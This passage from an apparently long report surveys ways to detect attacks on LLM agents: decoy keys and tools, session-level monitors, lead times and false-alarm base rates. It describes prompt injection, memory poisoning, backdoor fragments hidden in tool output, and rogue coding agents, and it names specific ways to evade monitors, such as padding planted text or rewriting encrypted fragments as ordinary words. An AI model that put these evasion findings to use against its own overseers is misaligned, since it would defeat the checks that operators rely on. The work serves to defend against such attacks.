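The third experiment tested revocation under harder conditions, on Google Cloud with a scripted attacker in place of a model. The script gave the attacking client a valid key, confirmed that it worked, and had the client log in to a decoy server. The gateway revoked the client's access 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. The first refused export came within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, although the key was still valid. A legitimate client on the same system completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected a forged alert from the attacker. Such alerts could otherwise lock out real customers.

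In the fourth experiment, several attacking agents shared the system with one legitimate agent. Ghifiardi ran it four times:

| Agents controlled by | Attackers blocked | What happened to the legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | 4 | It exported records normally |
| The 4-billion-parameter model | 4 of 5 | It used the decoy key, and the gateway blocked it |
| The 9.7-billion-parameter model, with a three-minute limit | 0 of 5 | It ran out of time |
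| The same larger model, with more time | 3 of 5 | It saw the decoy key but didn't use it, and never exported |

In the last run, the gateway blocked three attackers 39 to 59 seconds after they received the decoy key and refused their next 58 requests. The other attackers kept their access because each agent had its own identity. Blocking agents individually protects legitimate clients, but blocking one agent doesn't end a group's attack. None of the attackers exported real records, but all 90 of their export requests in this run went to an address that didn't exist, so revocation alone doesn't explain that result.

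The legitimate agent in the second run already had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debug page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. It had touched a decoy page and then a planted credential, a sequence that Kadam thought had only one explanation. A debugging agent that tries a second account from a configuration file would set off the same alarm if that account were a decoy.

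An alarm triggered when an agent read the decoy key would have sounded up to a minute earlier in the last run, but it would also have flagged the legitimate agent that saw the key and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends treating use of a decoy as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with short, reversible blocks. Even these can affect uninvolved users if the gateway identifies clients by network address, because an entire office may share one address.

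### Decoys against unknown flaws

Ghifiardi's control assumes that the defender knows about the weakness and can close it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested decoys on web applications with flaws that the defender hadn't been told about. Claude Opus 4.8 read each application's source code, planned decoy pages and fake keys, and listed parts that an attacker might target. If a client touched a decoy or sent an attack-like request to a listed part, a router moved the client to an isolated copy of the application.

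| Attacker | Set of applications | Broken into without the defence | Broken into with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The 40 used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions. In the middle row, nine of its 40 runs with the defence on were invalid or never started, so the zero there covers the other 31. ARTEX's exploits often still worked, but only on the copy. In those 31 runs, the router identified ARTEX as an attacker after a median of six requests, or about 27 seconds.

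The router acted on a decoy or fake address in only 14 of the 31 runs. In the other 17, it acted on an attack-like request. Roh and colleagues didn't test a version that blocked the same clients, so the benefit of moving them to a copy instead is unknown. They also had a harmless program browse the applications in 117 runs, and the router never moved it. But the program only followed links, whereas real customers also log in, search and upload files.

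ARTEX had to search for a way in, which gave it many chances to touch a decoy. Ghifiardi's first agent found a leaked key almost immediately and touched no decoys. Decoys are therefore more likely to prevent harm when the attacker has to search for a flaw, provided the alarm changes what the attacker can reach.

In tests by Tracebit, which sells decoys, the decoys usually gave a warning but did not stop the attack. *AI Agents vs. Canaries* covers 951 attacks by ten models on a cloud environment. Tracebit reports that in 95.9% of the successful attacks, a decoy had raised an alarm before the attacker succeeded. In the company's later *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), agents facing ordinary decoys still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, and in 41 of them within five minutes. A team that needs ten minutes to respond would have been too late in most of these runs. When Tracebit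 added nine kinds of trap that waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets, the agents succeeded in only 13 of 70 runs.

### The cost of decoys and the meaning of silence

Decoys on a network cost little to set up. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, planning them typically cost $2.00 to $2.40 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. SANS recommends using decoys liberally, including fake identities and fake software package servers.

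Decoys in an agent's tool list add to the model's processing, because it reads their definitions at every step. If each definition takes 300 tokens, five decoys add 1,500 tokens per step, or 75,000 over a fifty-step session, although caching can reduce the extra processing. Decoys might also distract the agent. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed fewer tasks when they had more than 300 tools, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 mostly handled that many. Five extra tools are unlikely to overload a current model, but if a decoy looks useful enough for a hijacked agent to call, a harmless agent may call it too.

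An attack that doesn't explore may never trigger a decoy. If the email to the clerk's assistant names the payroll folder, the assistant has no reason to try a decoy administrator tool. A decoy file inside that folder could still expose the theft if the assistant tries to mail out everything it finds. The firm should raise the alarm when the assistant tries to send the file, because it might open the file during a legitimate search.

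*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that some attacking agents can also recognise decoys. But when Horizon3, a security company, tested 21 models on written scenarios, the models chose the trap about 73% of the time even after identifying it in their reasoning. The models had no tools and made each decision from a single prompt, so the rate could differ in a real attack.

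An untouched decoy is better evidence that a session is harmless if most attacks would have touched it. Suppose one session in 100 is an attack. If 30% of attacks touch the decoy, a session that leaves it alone still has a 0.7% chance of being an attack. If 95% do, the chance falls to about 0.05%. Schneier and colleagues found almost no probing in attacks on known products, so an untouched decoy tool in a popular assistant is very weak evidence that a session is harmless. The evidence is stronger for an agent that a firm built for itself, because an outsider would have to explore it to find out what it contains.

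Decoys are most useful once a firm has fixed the weaknesses it knows about, and in places an intruder is likely to search, such as a store of access keys. They can also provide the recordings of real probing that researchers lack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a policy report on detecting attacking agents, urge organisations that already run honeypots to start collecting data on agents' behaviour. A firm should also access its own decoys from time to time to check that they still raise alerts, since a lack of alerts may mean that the decoys are broken.

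## How early does monitoring a whole session raise the alarm?

A decoy gives no warning unless the attacker touches it, but a check that rescores the whole session after every step can use any other evidence the attack leaves. In the best published result, such a check flagged nearly every successful attack with about twelve steps left. It almost never flagged an attack before the attacker's first planted text appeared, and it did much worse when that text looked ordinary.

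### Scoring a growing record

After each step, the check reads the session so far, gives it a score, and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. The lead time is the number of steps or seconds between that alarm and the harmful action. Suppose a check gives these scores as the clerk's assistant follows the malicious email:

| Step | What the assistant does | Score |
|---|---|---|
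| 1 | Lists the morning's messages | 0.05 |
| 2 | Opens the attacker's email | 0.30 |
| 3 | Checks which folders it can search | 0.55 |
| 4 | Saves the instructions in its notes | 0.70 |
| 5 | Searches for the payroll records | 0.85 |
| 6 | Mails them to the attacker | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the alarm comes at step 5, one step before the theft. With a threshold of 0.5, it comes at step 3, which leaves three steps and gives the firm a chance to stop the assistant from saving the note. But more harmless sessions will reach 0.5 at some point. If one in 100 peaks above 0.8 and eight in 100 peak above 0.5, the lower threshold gives two more steps of warning but produces eight times as many false alarms. An operator should therefore set the threshold using the highest score each harmless session reaches, not the score of a typical step.

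A very early alarm may be luck. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), a running risk score often peaked before the injected text arrived, unless the researchers filtered out noise. An alarm at that peak would seem to come with a long lead time, even though there was nothing to detect yet. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) addresses this by crediting a monitor only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal.

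Early alarms can also interrupt an agent that would have behaved well. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a session in which a patient asked an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant. A detector that reads the model's internal state crossed its alarm threshold at the request, before the agent had acted.

### Malicious fragments in tool results

In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured lead time against an attack that hides a program in pieces. A manager agent divides a task among several other agents, and the attacker controls some of their tools. Each poisoned tool returns its normal result followed by a fragment of an encrypted program. The fragment is meaningless to the agents, so they carry on with the task. After the run, a component that the attacker also controls collects four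 fragments from the agents' memory, decrypts them and runs the program.

The researchers recorded 2,082 runs, averaging 14 steps, with five open models and two sets of tools. One set queried a company database, and the other looked up weather, news and geography. No fragment appeared in 1,101 runs. In another 553, fragments appeared but the program failed to assemble or run. The attack succeeded in the other 428.

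Their main detector was a small statistical classifier that measured, among other things, how random the tools' output looked. They trained one version on complete runs and another on partial runs of every length:

| Training data | Threshold | Successful attacks flagged | Median steps left | Runs without fragments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 0.9 | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% |
| Complete runs | 0.75 | 94.9% | 4 | 0.2% |
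| Complete runs | 0.5 | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% |
| Partial runs | Set for about 1% false alarms | 99.5% | 12 | 1.1% |

Lowering the threshold raised the alarm two steps earlier. Training on partial runs moved it another seven steps earlier, probably because records with just one fragment of an attack differ from the complete attacks the classifier was otherwise trained on.

The 1.1% excludes failed attacks, which the researchers label as safe because the program never ran. With those included, the detector trained on partial runs flagged 27.6% of safe runs, which implies that it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks. A firm would probably want those alarms, since someone had tampered with its tools, so 1.1% is the better guide to how often the detector would raise needless alarms.

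Of the attacks the monitor detected, it flagged fewer than 1% before the first fragment arrived, because the record contained no sign of the attack until then. The long time between the alarm and the program running comes mostly from the attack's design, because the first fragment tends to arrive near the start and the program can't run until all the agents have finished. An attack that ran as soon as everything it needed was in place would leave less time. The researchers also worked from recorded runs and didn't interrupt a live one. To use the warning, a defender would have to keep the agents' memory from reaching the component that assembles the program.

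### How much the earlier steps helped

Encrypted text is easy to spot in ordinary tool output, so Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested whether the detector needed the rest of the session at all. They compared it with one that saw only the latest step. They then rewrote the fragments in the recorded runs as ordinary English words, which removed the random look of the encryption, and tested both detectors with and without a measure of text length. The table shows the share of successful attacks flagged when the threshold allowed about 1% false alarms on runs without fragments:

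| Fragments | Text length measured | Whole record so far | Latest step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 99.3% | 100% |
| Encrypted | No | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 65.2% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary words | No | 44.4% | 30.4% |

When the fragments stood out, the detector nearly always needed only one step. Seeing the earlier steps helped more when it had neither cue, but it then missed more than half the attacks. In that case, using the whole record improved results for all five models with the database tools but worsened them for four of the five with the other tools.

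A looser threshold can catch most of the missed attacks, but it also raises more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier trained on complete runs still flagged 98.6% of attacks without either cue. But its median first alarm moved from step 7 to step 12 when the length measure was removed, and it flagged only 22.3% of attacks before the last fragment arrived. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the runs raised the alarm much earlier, at a median of step 2, though it also lost accuracy when moved between the two sets of tools.

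General safety monitors failed on this attack because the agents behaved normally throughout. AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs, harmless or not.

These monitors might do better on jailbreaks and reconnaissance, which do change what an agent does, but the study didn't test either stage. Its results suggest that an alarm can come no earlier than when the agent reads a planted jailbreak or, for reconnaissance, when it starts to look around. They also suggest that a jailbreak written in odd encodings will be much easier to catch as the agent reads it than one that makes a polite, false claim of authority.

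### Before the first email

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies an attack that leaves a trace in the agent's actions. The attacker plants a document that gets an agent to save a rule in its memory, such as a rule to email reports to an outside address. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and sends the email. Leong's classifier sees only the names and order of the tool calls in that later session, not the contents or the recipient.

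Leong measures it by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen successful attack a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is calculated without setting a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator would get.

The AUC was 0.990 on complete sessions and 0.934 when Leong cut each record just before the first email, before anything had left the system. With the shortened records, the classifier therefore ranked about seven in 100 pairs of sessions wrongly, instead of one.

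Both figures probably overstate the classifier's performance. Its 19 features took only 22 different combinations of values across 2,520 sessions, so nearly every test session had a combination that also appeared in training. When Leong split the data so that no pairing of model and defence appeared in both training and testing, the AUC for complete sessions fell to 0.907. The cut was also uneven, shortening all 1,919 successful attacks but only 240 of the 601 failed ones, because the rest never sent an email.

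The larger problem is that all of those sessions had been poisoned. Leong ran the complete-session classifier on 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, and it flagged 24.7% of them when the agent could choose whether to consult its memory and 57.6% when the instructions required it to. It flagged every harmless session where the agent looked something up before sending an email, and none of the others. Even at the lower rate, if one session in 100 were an attack, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. The version that stops before the first email has the same weakness.

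Checking for outside recipients didn't solve this. An alarm that required both a memory lookup and an outside address still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. Leong has withdrawn an earlier recommendation to use the classifier as a first filter.

Looking up a stored address is much like reconnaissance, because both the attack and a lot of legitimate work require it. The lookup happens early enough to be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show whose purpose it serves.

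Sometimes the lookup doesn't appear in the record, because the software around the model fetches memories and adds them to the prompt. In tests with GPT-4.1, the classifier flagged all 39 successful attacks in which the agent used a tool to read its memory, and none of the 57 in which the software supplied the memory. An operator can partly fix this by logging such retrievals as separate events. Reconnaissance can also be missing from the record, as with the shop chatbot, whose instructions already described the tables.

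### Borrowing from fraud detection

Banks seldom judge a payment entirely by itself. They also look at how quickly it follows other payments, whether the recipient is new and how many attempts have failed. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, built a check for agents on the same principle. It computes 42 features after each turn, in five groups. The researchers also trained a version on each group alone:

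| Group | Examples of what it measures | Attacks stopped using this group alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Length, suspicious words, attempts to override instructions | 62% |
| Session | Retries, refused or failed actions, variety of tools | 86% |
| Tool | The tool the agent proposes to use, and whether it fits the request | 0% |
| Context | Untrusted outside content, sensitive resources | 33% |
| Trajectory | Rising risk, bursts of risky calls, new recipients, a sensitive file read shortly before an outside message | 87% |
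| All five | | 94% |

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 interactions from templates and tested the check on 1,200 harmless ones and 1,200 attacks. The attacks were of four kinds, each two to four turns long. In the simplest, the agent reads a sensitive file and emails it to an outsider. A longer version starts with harmless web requests. In the third, the agent moves gradually from low-risk tools to high-risk ones. In the fourth, it reads several sensitive files in quick succession before sending one message.

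The main comparison, from a separate run of the full check, shows how much the history helped:

| Check | Partial attack records flagged | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule on the current turn | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text classifier on the current turn | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Text classifier on the last three turns | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| Fraud-style check on the whole session | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

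The fraud-style check stopped 92% of attacks but flagged only 66% of partial records. The second figure is lower because every partial record of an attack counts as an attack, even if it contains only a harmless opening, while a single alarm before the harmful action is enough to stop the attack.

The text classifier did poorly on single turns partly because Yu and colleagues deliberately spread the signs of attack over several turns, which left little to detect in any one of them. The keyword rule did better mainly because some turns contained the names of sensitive files. These results show that features of the whole session can detect a pattern spread across turns, but they don't show how often real attacks have such a pattern.

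Yu and colleagues don't report lead times. The attacks last four turns at most, so no alarm could have come more than three turns before the harm. None of the attacks includes a separate jailbreak stage or has the agent find out which tools it has. The session features, which count refused and failed actions, are the closest to signs of reconnaissance. On their own, they did almost as well as the trajectory features. They might do worse on real traffic, since harmless coding agents also retry blocked actions, as Codex did in Sophos' data.

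### Warning before a chatbot gives in

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures lead time for the jailbreak stage, but in chats rather than agent sessions. It counts the turns between the alarm and the model's first harmful answer. Its monitor reads the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before each reply and converts it into a measure of risk.

One turn of a gradual jailbreak may look only slightly risky, so the monitor adds up the evidence with a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum":

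new total = max(0, old total + this turn's evidence − usual evidence in harmless chats)

In a harmless chat, the running total stays near zero. Suppose the alarm level is 3 and the evidence from five turns differs from the usual amount by 0.8, 1.1, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.9. The total goes from 0.8 to 1.9, 1.7, 2.7 and then 3.6, so the alarm goes off on the fifth turn, although no single turn added more than 1.1.

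Yan and colleagues added a way to raise the alarm sooner. When the risk total is close to the limit, a small second model predicts how the chat would develop if the user's next messages were typical attacks, and how it would if they were harmless. If the attack messages would push the risk up much further, the monitor raises the alarm before the total reaches the limit.

On three test sets, the whole-session monitor raised the alarm an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the harmful answer and flagged 6.6% to 8.0% of harmless conversations. Five guard models that judged each turn separately raised the alarm an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns after the harmful answer. One turn is enough time for software to block the next reply. But in an agent session, one turn from the user can set off dozens of tool calls, so it isn't clear how this lead would carry over.

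A monitor that adds up evidence over a session works only if the attack raises its scores. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), 42.10% of 6,000 conversations ended in a successful jailbreak, but a monitor of this kind raised an alarm in only 13.82% because the attacks' wording didn't raise the scores. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) uses the same approach to detect slow prompt injection, but its monitor has no calibrated false-alarm rate.

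### Alarms with a limit on false alarms

Each time a monitor rechecks a session after a new step, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect in systems that grade language models, rather than in attacks. An ordinary statistical test, repeated after every observation, raised a false alarm on 67% of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 75% in another. A test designed for repeated checks did so on 3%.

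This design is called a sequential test. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by how many times as likely that step is in an attack as in harmless work. Suppose 10% of harmless steps and 40% of attack steps look suspicious. A suspicious step multiplies the value by 40/10, or 4, and an ordinary step multiplies it by 60/90, or about 0.67.

In a harmless session these changes cancel out on average (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.67 = 1). If an operator sets the alarm at 20, a theorem in probability then guarantees false alarms in at most 5% (one in 20) of harmless sessions, however long they last. If the first four steps are suspicious, suspicious, ordinary and suspicious, the value goes to 4, 16, 10.7 and 42.7, and the alarm is raised at step 4. To limit false alarms to 1%, the operator would have to set the alarm at 100, and it would take at least one more suspicious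 step to raise it.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a test of this kind across an agent's tasks. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as the chance of a suspicious event in normal use never exceeds the assumed rate, whatever has happened before. Legitimate debugging could break that condition, because one failed command often leads to several more.

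*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes a similar alarm that software can check after each tool call. *E-valuator* (2025) applies a sequential test to step-by-step scores of an agent's work, but it predicts whether the final output will be wrong. Fernandez Arias and colleagues point out that two other early-warning systems for agents, PrefixGuard and AgentForesight, also predict task failure. PrefixGuard learns from past records to score the risk of a run so far, and AgentForesight tries to raise an alarm at the first decisive mistake. Neither is designed to detect an attack that leaves the task intact, such as one where the clerk's assistant summarizes the morning's mail perfectly but also sends the payroll file to a stranger.

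A simpler method may work as well. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed threshold, chosen from labelled examples. To limit false alarms to 1% with 999 harmless examples, the threshold must be set so that at most nine of those examples cross it at any point. The limit then holds on average for new harmless sessions, provided they resemble the examples.

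On two sets of harmful exchanges with chatbots, this fixed threshold raised alarms earlier than two versions of E-valuator's test. All the methods kept false alarms within the chosen limit. How many harmful exchanges they caught depended mostly on the model supplying the scores. They caught nearly all of them when that model was trained for that kind of data, but fewer than 80% when Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored conversations from Anthropic's red-team testers.

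The same calculation can limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. That limit would apply only to attacks like the labelled examples, and researchers don't yet have suitable recordings of reconnaissance to calibrate it on.

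## Do reported detection rates hold in deployment?

Published detection rates usually overstate what an operator would get. Most test sets contain far more attacks than real traffic does, and when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. This problem is worst for detectors that look for the early stages of an attack, because they have to run on nearly everything an agent reads and does. Many detectors also become less accurate when an agent uses tools or does tasks that weren't in the training data.

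### Rare attacks

A check's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, depends on its error rates and on the base rate, the share of sessions that are attacks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are attacks, and a check detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. About 10 of its 110 alarms are real, a precision of 9%. Detecting every attack would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. In general, if a check catches nearly every attack, roughly half its alarms are real when its false-alarm rate equals the base rate.

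Nobody knows the base rate of attacks on agents in general, and it probably varies enormously. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence automated screening. Most of this was keywords, such as extra skills. By their figures, about one CV in 1,400 contained a hidden instruction.

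Injections are much rarer on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true number is higher, since the search would miss unusual wording, but many of the injections came from site owners trying to protect their content or identify bots. At that rate, the 99% check would raise about 1,250 false alarms for every real injection.

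Zhang and colleagues also tested three existing injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden text. One found 87 of the 100 but also flagged nearly all the other CVs, so its precision was only 0.9%. The other two had precisions of 58% and 46% but found only seven and five of the 100. They were built to detect commands, and most of the hidden text contained none.

### False alarms that add up

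A check that runs at every step has many chances to be wrong. If its false-alarm rate per step is *f* and its errors are independent, then over *n* steps:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it will flag about 13% of harmless 14-step sessions and about 40% of harmless 50-step sessions. To wrongly flag only 1% of 14-step sessions, it could flag only about one harmless step in 1,400. In practice errors often cluster, since a check that misreads one log file will probably misread the next, so fewer sessions are affected.

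Suppose each of the 10,000 sessions has 14 steps, and an early check examines every step with a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags about 1,300 harmless sessions, so even if it catches all 10 attacks, fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are attacks. A late check with the same false-alarm rate examines only messages to outside addresses. If 1,000 sessions send one such message, including all 10 attacks, it wrongly flags about 10 sessions. If it also catches all 10 attacks, half its alarms are real. This share is higher because the late check runs only once per session, and attacks are ten times as common among the sessions it examines.

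An operator can limit false alarms per session instead of per step, but the monitor then misses more. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor with such a limit that predicts when a computer-using agent will fail at its task. With the per-run false alarm rate limited to 10%, it detected 42.3% of failures and wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful runs. The median warning came 31 steps before the end of the run.

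### Testing detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues reviewed the evaluations of eleven detectors of hijacked or misbehaving agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, six included no test on data from a second source, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector. The share affects precision, the fraction of flagged sessions that are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless sessions has a precision of 97% when 86% of sessions are attacks, but 8% when 2% are.

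They then trained simple detectors on AgentDrift, the collection of artificial sessions, and tested them there and on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. They ran Meta's AlignmentCheck on the same sessions without any training. The table compares them by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Detector | AUC on AgentDrift | Precision on AgentDrift if 2% of sessions are attacks | AUC on AgentDojo | AUC on AgentDojo after training there |
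|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 5.4% | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 7.6% | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Behaviour and order of tool calls | 0.936 | 23.8% | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Words in the whole record | 0.999 | 100% | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 7.3% | 0.930 | – |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 5.4% | 0.934 | – |

A detector can have a high AUC and still raise far more false alarms than real ones. One with an AUC of 0.879 caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Its precision also depended on the harmless sessions in the test. It would be 11.7% if they were all ordinary and 3.9% if they all contained something that resembled an attack. A precision figure therefore means little unless the researchers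 describe the harmless sessions they used.

The word-based detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, but it had mostly learned how the artificial sessions were written. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of attacked ones. The same detector flagged nothing on AgentDojo. Wording can also distinguish AgentDojo's hijacked sessions, since five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of them and in none of the harmless ones.

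### New tools and new data

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. The same designs did much better when trained on other AgentDojo tasks (last column of the table), so the failure wasn't due to AgentDojo itself.

New tools alone can cause much of this drop in performance. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of more and more tools in the AgentDrift test sessions to simulate an agent acquiring tools the detector had never seen. With every name hidden, the AUC of the detector that uses the order of tool calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The detector that doesn't use tool names went from the weakest of the three behavioural detectors to the strongest because its AUC stayed at 0.830. The ranking changed when about half the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

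The detector's training data had included no unknown tools, so it had not learned how to handle them. The researchers partly fixed this by randomly hiding one in five tool names during training. The false-alarm rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names they hid in the test, although the AUC still fell to 0.794. The problem is especially relevant to reconnaissance because attackers need it most against agents that firms have built themselves, often with tools that appear in no public dataset.

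Some detectors also relied on the length of the text that tools return, and the attacker controls that length. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that counts tools, and from 68.2% to zero for the one that uses their order. The researchers didn't test whether the longer planted text would still hijack an agent.

AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, perhaps because it judges whether an action serves the user's request and doesn't read tool output. But at a 2% attack rate, its built-in alarm rule would produce mostly false alarms. Its precision on AgentDojo would be 9.6% with Llama, the open model, and 32.0% (uncertainty range 20% to 59%) with Sonnet 5.5, the commercial model. That advantage didn't carry over to AgentDrift. Meta had already evaluated the monitor on AgentDojo, so the better results there may be somewhat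 optimistic.

All these figures describe finished sessions, so they don't show how many alarms came during a jailbreak or reconnaissance. AlignmentCheck could run live because it evaluates each action using only the actions before it.

### Detectors that learn the test set

The test set with 86% attacks comes from *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), in which Zavrak trained detectors on recorded sessions from 80 tasks. Researchers often split sessions into training and test sets at random, so sessions from the same task end up in both. Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn to recognise the tasks instead of the attacks.

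Zavrak measured the effect by comparing a random split with one in which no task appeared in both the training and test sets. A detector given only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments had an AUC of 0.898 on the random split and 0.640 when the tasks were kept separate. A detector given the contents of the calls fell from 0.992 to 0.891. The size of the drop depends on the data. In AgentDrift, where all the tasks in a subject area share one set of tools, Abbasi and colleagues found almost no difference when they held tasks out.

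Of Zavrak's detectors, the one with the highest AUC on unseen tasks caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. About 99% of its alarms would be real at the dataset's attack rate, but only about 21% would be if 2% of sessions were attacks. It also examines sessions only after they end.

Probes can similarly rely on signs of which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset is enough to label the prompt. A separate classifier could identify the dataset 96.6% of the time. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with a standard random split, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points, and standard methods for reducing such shortcuts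 didn't eliminate it.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that probes that screen tool outputs for injections also learn patterns in the surrounding conversation. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool's output longer. The researchers trained a classifier on seven numbers, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest output, without giving it any text or the model's internal activity. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the standard probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

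They then built harmless versions of each attack at the same point in the same task. They added two kinds to the training data of new probes, outputs with no injection and harmless notices formatted like an attack, and kept harmless instructions to people for testing only. The table shows the median share flagged across six models at the default threshold:

| Tool output | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
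|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes detected something about the injections, but at this threshold they also flagged most of the harmless versions. The new probes raised far fewer false alarms, even on the harmless instructions, which were not in their training data. But in new applications they missed 42% of attacks written in plain text. The clerk's assistant would be a hard case for them, because office mail is full of harmless instructions to people.

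### Alarms that have to come early

A detector can have a high detection rate and still raise its alarms at times when they are not useful. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) generated 9,429 coding-agent sessions based on 127 patterns of security incidents, and marked the step where each rogue agent first departed from its task. They gave each monitor one proposed action at a time, before the action ran, and recorded only the first alarm.

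A set of 847 text-matching rules detected 86.1% of the rogue sessions, but on average their first alarm came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. The rules were reacting to ordinary code, and they also flagged 77.8% of clean sessions. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, detected 95.4% of rogue sessions and flagged 5.6% of clean ones. In rogue sessions, 89% of its alarms came within three steps of the agent's first wrong action.

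Felicia and colleagues calculated that 60% of the judge's alarms would be real if 8.1% of sessions were rogue. With the same error rates, that share would fall to about 15% if 1% of sessions were rogue, and to less than 2% if 0.1% were. The false-alarm rate is estimated from only 108 clean sessions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 12%. Each clean session shared a task with a rogue one, which may have made it harder to classify than an everyday session.

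StepShield rewards monitors for raising an alarm soon after an agent goes wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether they can predict this before it happens. It contains 1,000 artificial sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical, such as rigging PhD admissions. The monitor sees only the earlier steps, each of which looks acceptable on its own.

The researchers set what they considered lenient standards. A monitor could miss up to 25% of the harmful sequences, and at least 70% of its alarms had to be real if 8% of sequences were harmful. None of the seven models they assessed this way met both standards. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the harmful sequences. Gemma 3 27B missed only 14%, but just 35% of its alarms would have been real. These sequences have hidden aims but no jailbreak. Newer models may do better, but the results suggest that judging intent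 from innocent-looking preparation is harder than spotting a violation.

### When a weak alarm is still useful

Low precision matters less when the response to an alarm causes little disruption and is reversible, such as holding outgoing mail for a few minutes. It also matters less when the alarms can go through another check before anyone has to act on them.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are attacks. A cheap filter reads every session, catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sessions. A slower judge catches 90% of the attacks it reads and wrongly flags 2% of harmless sessions. The operator could use either or both:

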